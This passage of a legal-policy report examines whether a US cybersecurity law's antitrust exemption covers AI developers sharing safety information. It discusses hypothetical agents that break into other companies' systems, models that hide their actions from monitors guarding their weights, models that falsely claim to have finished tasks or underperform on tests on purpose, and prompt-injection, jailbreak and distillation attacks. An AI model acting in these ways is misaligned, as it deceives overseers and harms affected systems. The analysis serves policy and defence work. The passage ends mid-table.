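The antitrust clause can protect a company that sends engineers to help a rival, but section 106 does not mention assistance, so the company could still face a claim from a customer whose data the engineers saw. Section 106 also protects a company that receives a warning, but not everything the company does in response. A developer that closes an account because of a rival's warning would have to defend that decision under its contract with the customer.

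The protection in section 106 is broader in one way than the committee proposed. The committee's bill would have let claims of gross negligence or wilful misconduct continue, but the enacted section has no such limit.

The Act does not override contracts, terms of service, trade secrets or intellectual property rights. A developer that has promised to keep a business customer's prompts confidential must still do so when it shares a jailbreak the customer's staff discovered. Any confidentiality agreement under which the developer tested a supplier's unreleased software also still applies.

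### The definitions that decide coverage

Whether the clause covers a given piece of AI safety information depends on a few definitions. In December 2022, Congress moved them to the list now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). The wording for the relevant terms is practically the same as in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), so the move should not have changed the exemption.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" one or more of these:

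- Malicious reconnaissance, in which someone probes or watches a system to find its weaknesses.
- A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability.
- A security vulnerability itself.
- A method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker through.
- Malicious command and control, in which someone finds, enters or uses a system remotely without permission.
- The actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of any stolen information.
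- Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

The committee described this list as narrow and exhaustive, limiting sharing to attackers' techniques and malicious software. The last item makes that hard to accept, because an "attribute" of a threat could be almost anything about it. The word "necessary" is probably a tighter limit, under which a company may describe the threat but should leave out anything its competitors don't need.

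The list is broader than the examples in the 2014 statement. It includes the harm from an incident, a subject the agencies did not explain. It also includes vulnerabilities, even those no one has attacked, whether the company bought the faulty product or sells it. The information therefore does not have to concern an outside attacker. This helps AI developers, because most of what they would share concerns weaknesses in their own products.

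A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the system, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Congress excluded actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that "solely" breach consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. For example, sharing a streaming password against the service's rules is not a cybersecurity threat for that reason alone.

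The committee stressed the word "solely". Many terms of service forbid hacking, and hacking that also breaches them still meets the definition. The committee wanted to exclude authorised activities that happen to cause trouble, such as a customer using a great deal of bandwidth.

A security control is a management, operational or technical control that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information against unauthorised efforts to harm them. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat such a control. These two definitions cause most of the difficulty with AI. Many of a chatbot's safeguards are meant to protect people outside the system from what the chatbot might tell a user, and these safeguards may not be security controls.

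The Act defines an information system as a set of information resources organised to collect, process, use or share information. It takes this definition from another federal statute and adds industrial control systems. Servers that run an AI model easily meet the definition. The harder question in the AI cases is usually whether anything has threatened the servers or their data.

### Where AI developers have a strong claim to the exemption

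It is unclear whether any court has interpreted the antitrust clause. The answers in the six cases below are based on the Act's wording and the committee's explanation, so a judge could disagree, particularly where the wording fits AI badly.

Theft of model weights is the easiest case. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are stored in files on the developer's servers, so a thief who breaks in and copies them has harmed the confidentiality of stored data. The exemption clearly allows the developer to tell its rivals how the thief entered, which addresses the stolen files went to and which weakness made the theft possible. The developer may also say that the thief took model weights, because the definition expressly includes a description of stolen information. The same applies if an employee copies the files without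 permission.

How much the developer may say about the stolen model is less clear. The definition includes an incident's "potential harm", and the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do. Rivals could reasonably want to know that the thief now has a tool for finding software flaws, since their own networks may be the next target. But if the developer has not released the model, a full account of its abilities would also tell rivals about a future product. The developer would be safest giving a short description of only the abilities that create a security risk.

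An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems is almost as clear a case. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer with little human direction. The Act defines a threat by an action and its likely effects, and does not require a human attacker. Reading the word "effort" to exclude software would also exclude self-spreading computer viruses, which are among the most familiar cyber threats. The developer may tell rivals how the agent got in, what it exploited and what traces it left, even though the threat came from the developer's own product.

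Rivals would also want to know why the agent did it, and the definition is harder to apply to that information. Suppose the developer traces the behaviour to how it rewarded the model in training. The cause is arguably an attribute of the threat, and knowing it could help competitors with similar training methods prevent the next break-in. The developer might also describe a change in training that stopped the behaviour. This change fits the definition of a defensive measure fairly well, since that can be any technique applied to an information system that prevents a known or suspected threat. But a training method affects much more than security, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to exempt exchanges about how companies build their main products. The exemption would be more likely to apply if the developer shared only the part of the method that prevents intrusions.

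The case for exemption is weaker when an incident never left a test environment. If a company authorises an agent to attack a dummy network, nobody has made an unauthorised effort to harm a system. But if the agent finds a real flaw in the test software, the company may share it as a security vulnerability.

### Jailbreaks

Whether the clause covers a jailbreak depends largely on what the jailbreak makes the model do. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that a company's AI assistant, on reading the page, sends the attacker its user's private emails. The attacker has then defeated a control that kept those emails confidential. On an ordinary reading of the Act, a description of the hidden instructions is a cyber threat indicator, and a filter that detects them is a defensive measure.

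A different jailbreak might make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. The chatbot runs normally, nobody reads anyone else's data and no file changes. The bypassed safeguard protects possible victims of the weapon, not the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the computer. On a plain reading, the safeguard is not a security control, so the jailbreak is not a method of defeating one.

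The best argument for covering the nerve-agent jailbreak is that it compromised the system's integrity. The developer configured the system to refuse certain requests, and the user made it behave otherwise without permission, much as an intruder might change a program's settings. But the user only sent text through the normal interface and changed nothing lasting in the system. Courts could accept or reject the argument, and a company's lawyers would probably hesitate to rely on it for an exchange meant to run for years.

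The exclusion for consumer terms of service has limited effect on jailbreaks. If the jailbreak harms the system's integrity, the user has done more than breach the terms, so the exclusion does not apply. If it harms no system or data, it is not a cybersecurity threat even without the exclusion. A plaintiff could also argue that the First Amendment protects the user's prompts as speech. That may be a fair point about a researcher who is testing the model to publish the results, but it would not help someone who uses the model to steal data.

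The jailbreak in the draft email is a better candidate for the exemption than the one about a nerve agent, because it produces detailed help breaking into a computer network. Even if the chatbot's own safeguard is not a security control, the jailbreak can be part of a method for attacking someone else's network. The Act defines a cybersecurity purpose as protecting "an information system" and does not require that the system belong to the company sharing the information. So the developer can argue that it is describing how attackers prepare a break-in and helping to prevent one.

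That argument does not cover the whole email equally well:

- The wording of the attack is probably a cyber threat indicator.
- The description of what the model could do once its safeguards had failed is probably protected as far as rivals need it to judge the threat, for example to learn that the model wrote working attack code. A complete set of test scores would be hard to call necessary.
- The filter that the team is building could be a defensive measure, because it is meant to prevent attacks. A plaintiff might reply that a filter still in development is not yet "applied to" a system.
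- The delay to next month's launch gets no protection.

The sentence about the launch would not automatically remove the exemption from the rest of the email, because the clause applies to the exchange of particular information. But it would give a plaintiff a reason to question the sender's purpose, so the lawyers' simplest advice would be to delete the sentence.

### Adversarial distillation through fraudulent accounts

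In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on answers obtained without permission from a competitor's model. It may open thousands of accounts under false names to hide from the competitor how many questions come from one place. Such campaigns have happened, and they are one reason developers want to share information about accounts.

Parts of such a campaign could clearly qualify. If the company uses stolen passwords to enter other customers' accounts, or overloads the service until customers cannot use it, it has attacked confidentiality or availability. Developers may then exchange the internet addresses and other technical traces of the attack.

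If the company pays for its accounts and does neither of those things, its conduct is harder to call a cybersecurity threat. The company gets the same answers from the competitor's model as any other customer would. The weights stay secret, the service keeps working, and the harm comes later, when the company trains a rival product. This resembles the committee's example of a customer who uses a lot of bandwidth, which the committee wanted to exclude.

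The strongest argument on the other side is that the company used false names. The developer would not have given it access had it known who was asking, so the access was arguably unauthorised. The developer could also argue that the answers together reveal how the model behaves, which it regards as confidential. But the definition requires an effort to harm the system or its data as well as a lack of permission. A court would have to decide whether millions of ordinary answers can amount to a loss of confidentiality, which the Act does not directly address.

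The exclusion for consumer terms could matter more here than in the jailbreak case. A ban on training competing models usually comes from the developer's terms of use, and if the company did nothing more than break that ban, the exclusion may apply. But it covers only *consumer* terms, and someone who distils a model through a business account has probably breached a commercial agreement instead. Oddly, the same questions might therefore be easier to treat as a threat when they come through a business account than through a personal subscription.

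Even if distillation counts as a threat, the exchange could violate the ban on sharing customer lists, because the people behind fraudulent accounts have signed up and paid and so are customers in a sense. A list of accounts closed for fraud helps other developers protect themselves and is of little use for dividing up a market, so a court would have good reason not to treat it as a customer list. A list that also showed what legitimate customers bought, or how much they spent, would be much harder to defend.

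Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for security companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he also favours an update that would define "things like distillation attacks", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The text supports both views, since companies could argue that the existing definitions apply to AI, but those that must decide quickly would benefit from not having to make that argument. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill (the 2026 bill) that would adapt the clause for AI.

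### Capability results and deceptive models

A model's high score on a biological-weapons evaluation falls clearly outside the clause because it describes a threat to people, not to an information system. Developers may have excellent reasons to share the result, but the exemption does not depend on how many lives the information could save.

The committee explained that one provision lets government bodies use threat indicators to respond to an imminent threat of death, including one from a weapon of mass destruction. That provision governs what the government may do with information that already qualifies as an indicator, so it does not add weapons research to what companies may exchange under the antitrust clause.

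A high score on a hacking evaluation is closer to the subject of the Act, but it probably does not qualify by itself either, because a cybersecurity threat is an action and nobody has yet used the ability that the score measures. The result is easier to protect when it comes with information that other companies can act on, such as a previously unknown flaw that the model found during the test and that they could repair. The score alone mainly shows them how good a competitor's model is.

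Evidence that a model deceives its overseers is the most difficult of the six cases, because the overseers may be protecting different things. A developer might run a monitoring program that stops an agent from copying its weights to an outside computer, and discover that the agent hides its actions from the program. The monitor is a security control because it protects the confidentiality of the weights. The agent's tendency to evade the monitor is an attribute of software that helps to defeat a security control, which is nearly the statutory definition of a security vulnerability. The developer would therefore have a good argument that it may share the evidence and the remedy.

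If the model instead falsely tells users it has finished a task, or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, the argument is very weak. The developer has learned something important about whether it can trust the model, but no security control has failed. A model that lies in one setting may be more likely to evade security monitoring in another, but if that possible link were enough, almost any fact about a model's behaviour would be an indicator, and the requirement that information be "necessary" would mean very little.

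Companies may still share information that falls outside the exemption, because the Act expressly leaves "otherwise lawful" disclosures alone. A developer that tells its rivals about a biological-weapons evaluation score would be judged under the rule of reason, as it would have been without the Act. It might well win, but the Act would not require a court to reject the claim.

### Is the Act in force in December 2026?

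The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November.

Congress originally gave the Act almost ten years. According to the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019), it was to run from 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025. Since that date passed, Congress has kept the Act alive through short extensions in bills that fund the government:

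| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | The Act lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | First extension |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | The Act lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Third extension, signed before the second ran out |

None of the extensions is known to have changed the antitrust clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that the first changed only the Act's duration, and Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports the same of the second. President Trump signed the third on 2 September 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* describes it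 as moving the Act's expiry date.

If the Act expires, it will still apply to authorised actions taken before it ended. A developer that shares an indicator on 10 December would therefore keep its protection even if a customer sued in the spring. If the developer instead shared the indicator on 12 December, after a lapse, it could rely only on ordinary antitrust law and the 2014 statement.

Congress made the second extension retroactive to the original expiry in 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a law firm's commentary. Companies that kept sharing during the lapses therefore regained their protection, but they could not have known at the time that they would.

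The main obstacle to a longer renewal is a dispute over online speech that has little to do with antitrust or AI. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term extension to include an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, and told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment". A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 for an extension of similar length, but as of early October 2026 the full House had not taken it up. Banks, utilities and other industries have since asked Congress to put a renewal through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta,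 2026).

The uncertainty already affects one AI project. The Treasury Department has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and government agencies are to find and repair software vulnerabilities as AI systems improve. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations wrote that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle "depends on the protections CISA 2015 provides". The associations were lobbying for an extension, so they had a reason to stress the danger. But anyone who sets up a permanent exchange for AI developers under the present clause would have to plan for the possibility that its antitrust exemption will lapse within weeks.

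## Did the statement and the Act make companies share more?

No one seems to have measured how much threat information companies exchanged with one another before April 2014, when DOJ and the FTC published their statement. Without that baseline, no one can say how much the statement or the 2015 Act increased sharing. The best figures come from a government programme that began after the Act passed, and they rise and fall sharply in years when the law did not change.

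### The government's sharing programme

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create a way for companies to send it threat information. To do this, a DHS agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Participants' computers send in indicators, such as hostile internet addresses, in a standard format. The agency hides the sender's identity and passes the indicators to the other participants in real time. Joining is free and voluntary, and participants include federal agencies, companies, state and local governments, foreign partners and ISACs.

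The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, has reviewed this work five times. The longest run of figures is in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
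| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Act's legal protections may have caused the growth up to 2020, but a free new service would probably have grown without them. Many participants also joined only to receive information. DHS OIG (2020) attributed the programme's limited progress in improving the quality of information partly to how few participants sent indicators back, and also to a shortage of staff and delays over technical standards. DHS OIG (2022) again found more participants but little improvement in quality.

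After 2020 the programme lost about two-thirds of its participants, although the Act's protections stayed the same. Federal agencies, which do not have to worry about antitrust suits, left at the same rate as everyone else (65 per cent between 2020 and 2024), so antitrust is unlikely to explain much of the decline. The auditors blamed the cybersecurity agency, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

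The number of indicators depended heavily on one or two contributors. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the inspector general attributed most of the collapse by 2022 to "a key Federal agency" that stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. The agency had been supplying roughly 9 million indicators. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one security platform that joined that March and passed on its clients' data.

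Even the 2024 total is inflated. The cybersecurity agency distributes indicators in two collections, one for federal agencies and one for all participants, and adds them together. DHS OIG attributes 83 per cent of the federal collection and 89 per cent of the collection for all participants to the new platform. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total almost certainly counts the same ones twice. Without the platform's indicators, the 2024 total would be about 1.5 million.

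The number of indicators shared does not measure how much they are used. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, shows that the programme's total rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, while the number that DOJ received from it fell by a third, from 184,310 to 123,172. The Department of Commerce told its reviewers that many indicators arrived with too little context to show whether they were still relevant. One Treasury security team said that information from the cybersecurity agency reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

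The biggest limitation for antitrust purposes is that the figures cover only a programme that runs through the government. If three banks warn one another through their ISAC, the warning isn't counted, even though the antitrust clause protects that kind of sharing. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether any companies that left the programme shared more or less among themselves.

The auditors also contacted 135 participants, 110 of them non-federal. Ten replied, all private entities, and said they found the programme useful and effective. Only 7 per cent responded, so these ten may well have been the most satisfied, and the published account does not say whether anyone asked them about antitrust.

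### What the official reviews concluded

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more positive. Its two-page summary from July 2025, *Cybersecurity* (2025), concludes that policies and actions under the Act "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and non-federal bodies. GAO based this on its earlier work and the inspectors general's reports. These showed that the agencies had issued the required procedures, built the sharing tools and removed personal information.

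GAO also wrote that non-federal bodies had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. That is hard to reconcile with the ISACs, which were already operating when DOJ and the FTC wrote their statement, though it may be true of automated sharing with the government. GAO did not compare how much information companies shared with one another before and after 2015.

The inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments report jointly every two years, and they tend to find improvement. In December 2019 they reported that sharing had "made progress", according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019), which complained that officials often praise information sharing without offering metrics. CyberScoop summarised the report on 2021 and 2022 as finding that federal agencies had broadly improved their ability to share.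 Yet the number of indicators in the automated programme fell by 92 per cent between 2021 and 2022.

Both findings can be true, because the inspectors general mostly assess whether agencies have adequate procedures and follow them. Their reviews show little about whether companies changed their behaviour, and even less about whether companies suffered fewer successful attacks. The Act told the reviewers to count only one outcome, prosecutions that used shared information, but they had no number to report because DOJ does not track it. Senior prosecutors could not recall a case in which such information had been used as evidence.

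The law firm Wiley, which advises companies, makes a stronger claim in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. It writes that organisations have shared more over the past decade, often relying on the Act. Its example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain it and passed information to 80 other countries. The example shows that companies cooperated while the Act was in force, but it does not show that they would have refused without it. Victims of a serious intrusion have strong reasons to want help.

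### What happened when the Act lapsed

The Act was not in force for six weeks from 1 October 2025, and that lapse is the closest thing to an experiment. If companies had been sharing only because of the Act's protections, they should have stopped or cut back. Before the lapse, officials at the cybersecurity agency told DHS OIG that the volume of indicators would probably fall if the Act expired, though they had no immediate plans to close the programme.

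The little available evidence suggests a small effect. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the lapse's impact on sharing as apparently "limited", but gives no figures. Bureaucracy Times reports that Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said in October 2026 that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. He is well placed to notice, but he was talking about the whole period of short extensions, and the Act was in force for most of it. His members are also security companies, for which threat intelligence is part of the business, and a hospital or a water company might be quicker to stop sharing.

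Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) says that the first extension resolved ambiguities about companies' participation in ISACs, which implies that some lawyers had been unsure about it during the lapse. It does not say that any company withdrew. In November 2026, 35 business associations seeking a ten-year renewal told Congress that the speed with which defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides" (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). The quoted passage contains no evidence from the two lapses.

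Even a careful count would have been difficult to interpret:

- Six weeks is a short time. Companies had standing arrangements and ten years of habit, and many probably expected Congress to renew the Act. It eventually did so retroactively.
- The lapse began on the same day as a government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing with federal agencies by itself.
- All the Act's protections lapsed together, so a fall in sharing could have been due to fear of privacy suits or public disclosure as easily as to antitrust.
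- The 2014 statement still applied, so companies had not lost all their reassurance about antitrust.

The Act may also have helped companies start sharing in 2015 but no longer have been necessary by 2025. The lapse is therefore evidence against only the strongest claim, that companies will stop sharing as soon as the exemption disappears. The second lapse, in early 2026, lasted three days, which is too short to be useful evidence. If the Act expires again on 11 December, an ISAC could learn more by counting its members' reports for a few months before and after that date.

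### What else keeps companies from sharing

The December 2025 joint report contains the most direct evidence that antitrust worries persisted after the Act passed. DOJ told the report's reviewers that some companies believe sharing threat information may endanger their operations and raise legal and competitive issues, "including implicating potential antitrust issues". The reviewers did their work at DOJ between January and July 2025, before the Act first lapsed, so these companies worried about antitrust while an exemption was in force.

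This is second-hand evidence, however. DOJ was describing what companies believe, and the joint report does not say how many hold the belief or whether it has stopped any of them from sharing. Antitrust takes up half a sentence in a long list of barriers that Intelligence Community OIG compiled from the departments:

| Barrier | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| Reputation and regulation | Some companies think that cooperating with law enforcement may harm their business or bring regulators down on them |
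| Classified material | Agencies cannot easily move secret indicators to unclassified systems, and declassified ones often arrive without context |
| Quality | Partners send vague, inaccurate or outdated reports that take staff time to sort |
| Fatigue | Industry partners receive more indicators than they can handle |
| Technology | Security products do not all support the current sharing formats |

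An antitrust exemption does nothing about any of these, or about privacy law or promises of confidentiality to customers. When companies or their advisers say that "liability" deters sharing, they may mean any of these risks. For example, according to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported in November 2026 that experts were concerned that uncertainty over liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. As reported, that finding is not specific to antitrust.

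Companies also have an economic reason not to share, which would remain even without legal risk. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled companies that each decide how much to spend on security and whether to share what they learn. When two companies share, each can reach the same level of security for less money. But a company does better still if it receives its partner's information and sends none. If every company reasons this way, none shares and they all spend too little on security. The researchers concluded that sharing needs a further incentive, such as a subsidy or a penalty for members that do not contribute.

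This fits the 2020 audit, which found that few participants sent indicators back, although some may have had nothing useful to send. An antitrust exemption makes sharing less risky for companies that are already willing, but it doesn't give free riders a reason to start.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added competition between the companies to a model of this kind. It found that sharing is worth more when the companies' products are closer substitutes, and that larger companies gain more from it. If this is right, the companies with the most to gain from an exchange are often the close rivals whose conversations most worry antitrust lawyers, which is a reason to make the legal position clear. But both works are theoretical, appeared at least a decade before the Act, and don't measure how much antitrust law deterred sharing.

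### A real obstacle or a perceived one?

The agencies and then Congress removed a real obstacle only if antitrust law had made some useful sharing unlawful, or at least risky enough that a well-advised company would have avoided it. The legal record contains little sign of this. DOJ cleared both cybersecurity exchanges it is known to have reviewed. The Senate committee that proposed the Act named no lawsuit over threat sharing. ISACs had operated for years without an exemption, and the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division thought the question was easy.

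The other reading is that companies and their lawyers overestimated the risk, so the measures mainly reassured them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* takes roughly this view, suggesting that the Act may not have moved the boundaries of antitrust law very much but "dramatically improved clarity and certainty". Its writers had developed a similar proposal for AI at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill, so they have an interest in the Act's success. They cite no figures on how companies responded. Even so, these supporters of a new exemption concede that the old one may have changed the law only slightly.

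This second reading fits the evidence better. The measures may still have been useful, because a company that wrongly fears a lawsuit withholds just as much as one with good reason to fear it. Reassurance is easy to give, and it could have had a large effect on a cautious legal department.

The problem with the second reading is that the reassurance seems to have been incomplete. DOJ was still hearing about companies' antitrust worries in 2025, eleven years after the guidance and nearly ten after the exemption. Perhaps those companies had never studied the Act, or their lawyers were unsure whether particular information met its definitions. They may also have used antitrust as an excuse for not helping a competitor. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the joint report does not distinguish between them.

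It is also impossible to tell how much of the reassurance came from the agencies and how much from Congress. The best evidence would come from the 20 months between the statement and the Act, when companies had guidance but no exemption. A sharp rise in sharing during those months would suggest that guidance was enough. But the government's programme did not begin until 2016, and no other source seems to have figures for the period.

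### Has anyone abused the exemption?

There is no documented case of companies using the exemption as cover for fixing prices, dividing markets or boycotting a supplier, and none of the audits mentions one. This is only mildly reassuring, because the auditors were not looking for such cases. The Act requires them to assess matters such as agencies' procedures, the handling of classified material, effects on privacy and barriers to sharing, but not misuse of the antitrust exemption.

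The reviewers asked specific questions about privacy, and all seven bodies said they had received no notices about a failure to remove unrelated personal information. Nobody has asked similar questions about prices or business plans. DHS OIG examined a sample of 64 indicators and defensive measures from 2023 and 2024 to check whether the government had classified them correctly.

Abuse would also be hard to detect. Companies that exchange threat information privately do not have to report it to the government, so an auditor would have no records to inspect. Threat data is of little use to a cartel, which is the better reason to think that abuse has been rare. That reason weakens if companies start to exchange information about their own products.

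## What do rival AI developers share now, and does antitrust law hold them back?

Six large AI developers already exchange information about weaknesses in their own products, under an agreement they signed through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in March 2025. Caution about antitrust law has probably slowed these exchanges and narrowed what the companies discuss, but it has not stopped them. The best evidence that this caution blocks useful sharing concerns adversarial distillation, but it comes mainly from the head of an organisation that the developers support.

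### The agreement of March 2025

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The FMF has had the task of setting up a secure way to share safety information since its launch in July 2023, and the companies signed an agreement 20 months later. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the FMF spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and establish "necessary legal protections". It does not specify how much of that work concerned antitrust law rather than, say, trade secrets.

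The FMF had begun with something simpler. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the FMF helped to notify researchers at the other companies. There was little legal risk in that, because anyone could read the publications. The agreement lets members share unpublished information too, in three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data).
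- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share likely attackers, their methods and cyber threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The third category has no counterpart in either cybersecurity exchange that DOJ cleared, because it concerns what a company's own product can do. If the security team with the draft email about a jailbreak worked for an FMF member, it could probably send most of that email through this channel today. The wording of the attack fits the first category and the description of what the model did fits the third, but the delay to next month's launch doesn't fit any of them.

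Members may use what they receive only for certain purposes. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing safety tests and repairing flaws in the recipient's own systems. Most have an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". Under one, members may use shared information in developing models, but only for safety-specific work such as creating training examples that close a known safety gap.

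These limits are easier to write than to enforce. A company can stop its engineers from training a product on a rival's collection of jailbreaks, but a manager who learns that the rival's next model is unusually good at finding software flaws cannot forget it when planning a launch. The FMF says it brings together the teams who build technical solutions to the risks, which helps if those teams have no say in product decisions. In its account, the FMF does not explain who checks that members keep to the permitted uses.

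### What the members report having shared

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum also reported using the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

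This evidence is thin. The FMF was reporting on its own work, and it did not give the number of reports or an example of a member fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The government's indicator programme, despite its faults, published yearly totals that auditors could question. The FMF also did not say how much members had shared in each category. None of its examples is clearly a capability result, so members may have made little use of that category, which is the most commercially sensitive.

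The agreement covers only the six companies. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member and no startups have joined. A startup whose chatbot has the same weakness as a member's may therefore never get the warning. The FMF said in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. DOJ's two favourable cybersecurity letters both concerned exchanges with open membership, so keeping smaller competitors out for long could itself create an antitrust problem.

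### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the closest rivals, have gone further than exchanging reports. In August 2025, they published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's testers, so they could see behaviour that an ordinary customer would not. But because the models were already on sale and the results were published, neither company learned much about what the other would launch next.

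The two companies presumably relied on their own lawyers instead of waiting months for a business review letter from DOJ. The FMF's members had also used their own lawyers to work out the terms of their agreement. Both arrangements show that lawyers at these companies will approve exchanges with direct competitors when the terms are clear and they have time to review them.

### Government channels

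The government has also tried to organise sharing, mostly for companies that use software rather than for rival AI developers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure industries.

Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, came a year later. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 to meet a requirement of a June executive order, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency contribute to it. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that advanced AI models discover in other software. A developer whose model found a weakness in a bank's payment system could report it there, but a jailbreak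 that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent is a flaw in the AI model itself.

Many developers also brief the government directly, including the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. A company that tells only the government faces little antitrust risk, but its competitors are no safer unless the government passes the warning on. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a company will limit what it shares through an exchange if joining exposes it to a legal duty to report incidents.

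### The distillation campaigns

Supporters of an antitrust exemption cite distillation more than any other case. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make small, cheap models from their own larger ones, but they object when a competitor does it to their models without permission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all described such attempts in February 2026.

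Google published the first account, on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers instructed it to keep its reasoning in the user's language, apparently to obtain the full text and copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and did not say how many accounts the attackers used.

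On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, report that OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. The employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*.

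Anthropic gave the most detailed figures on 23 February. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
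| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and computer vision |
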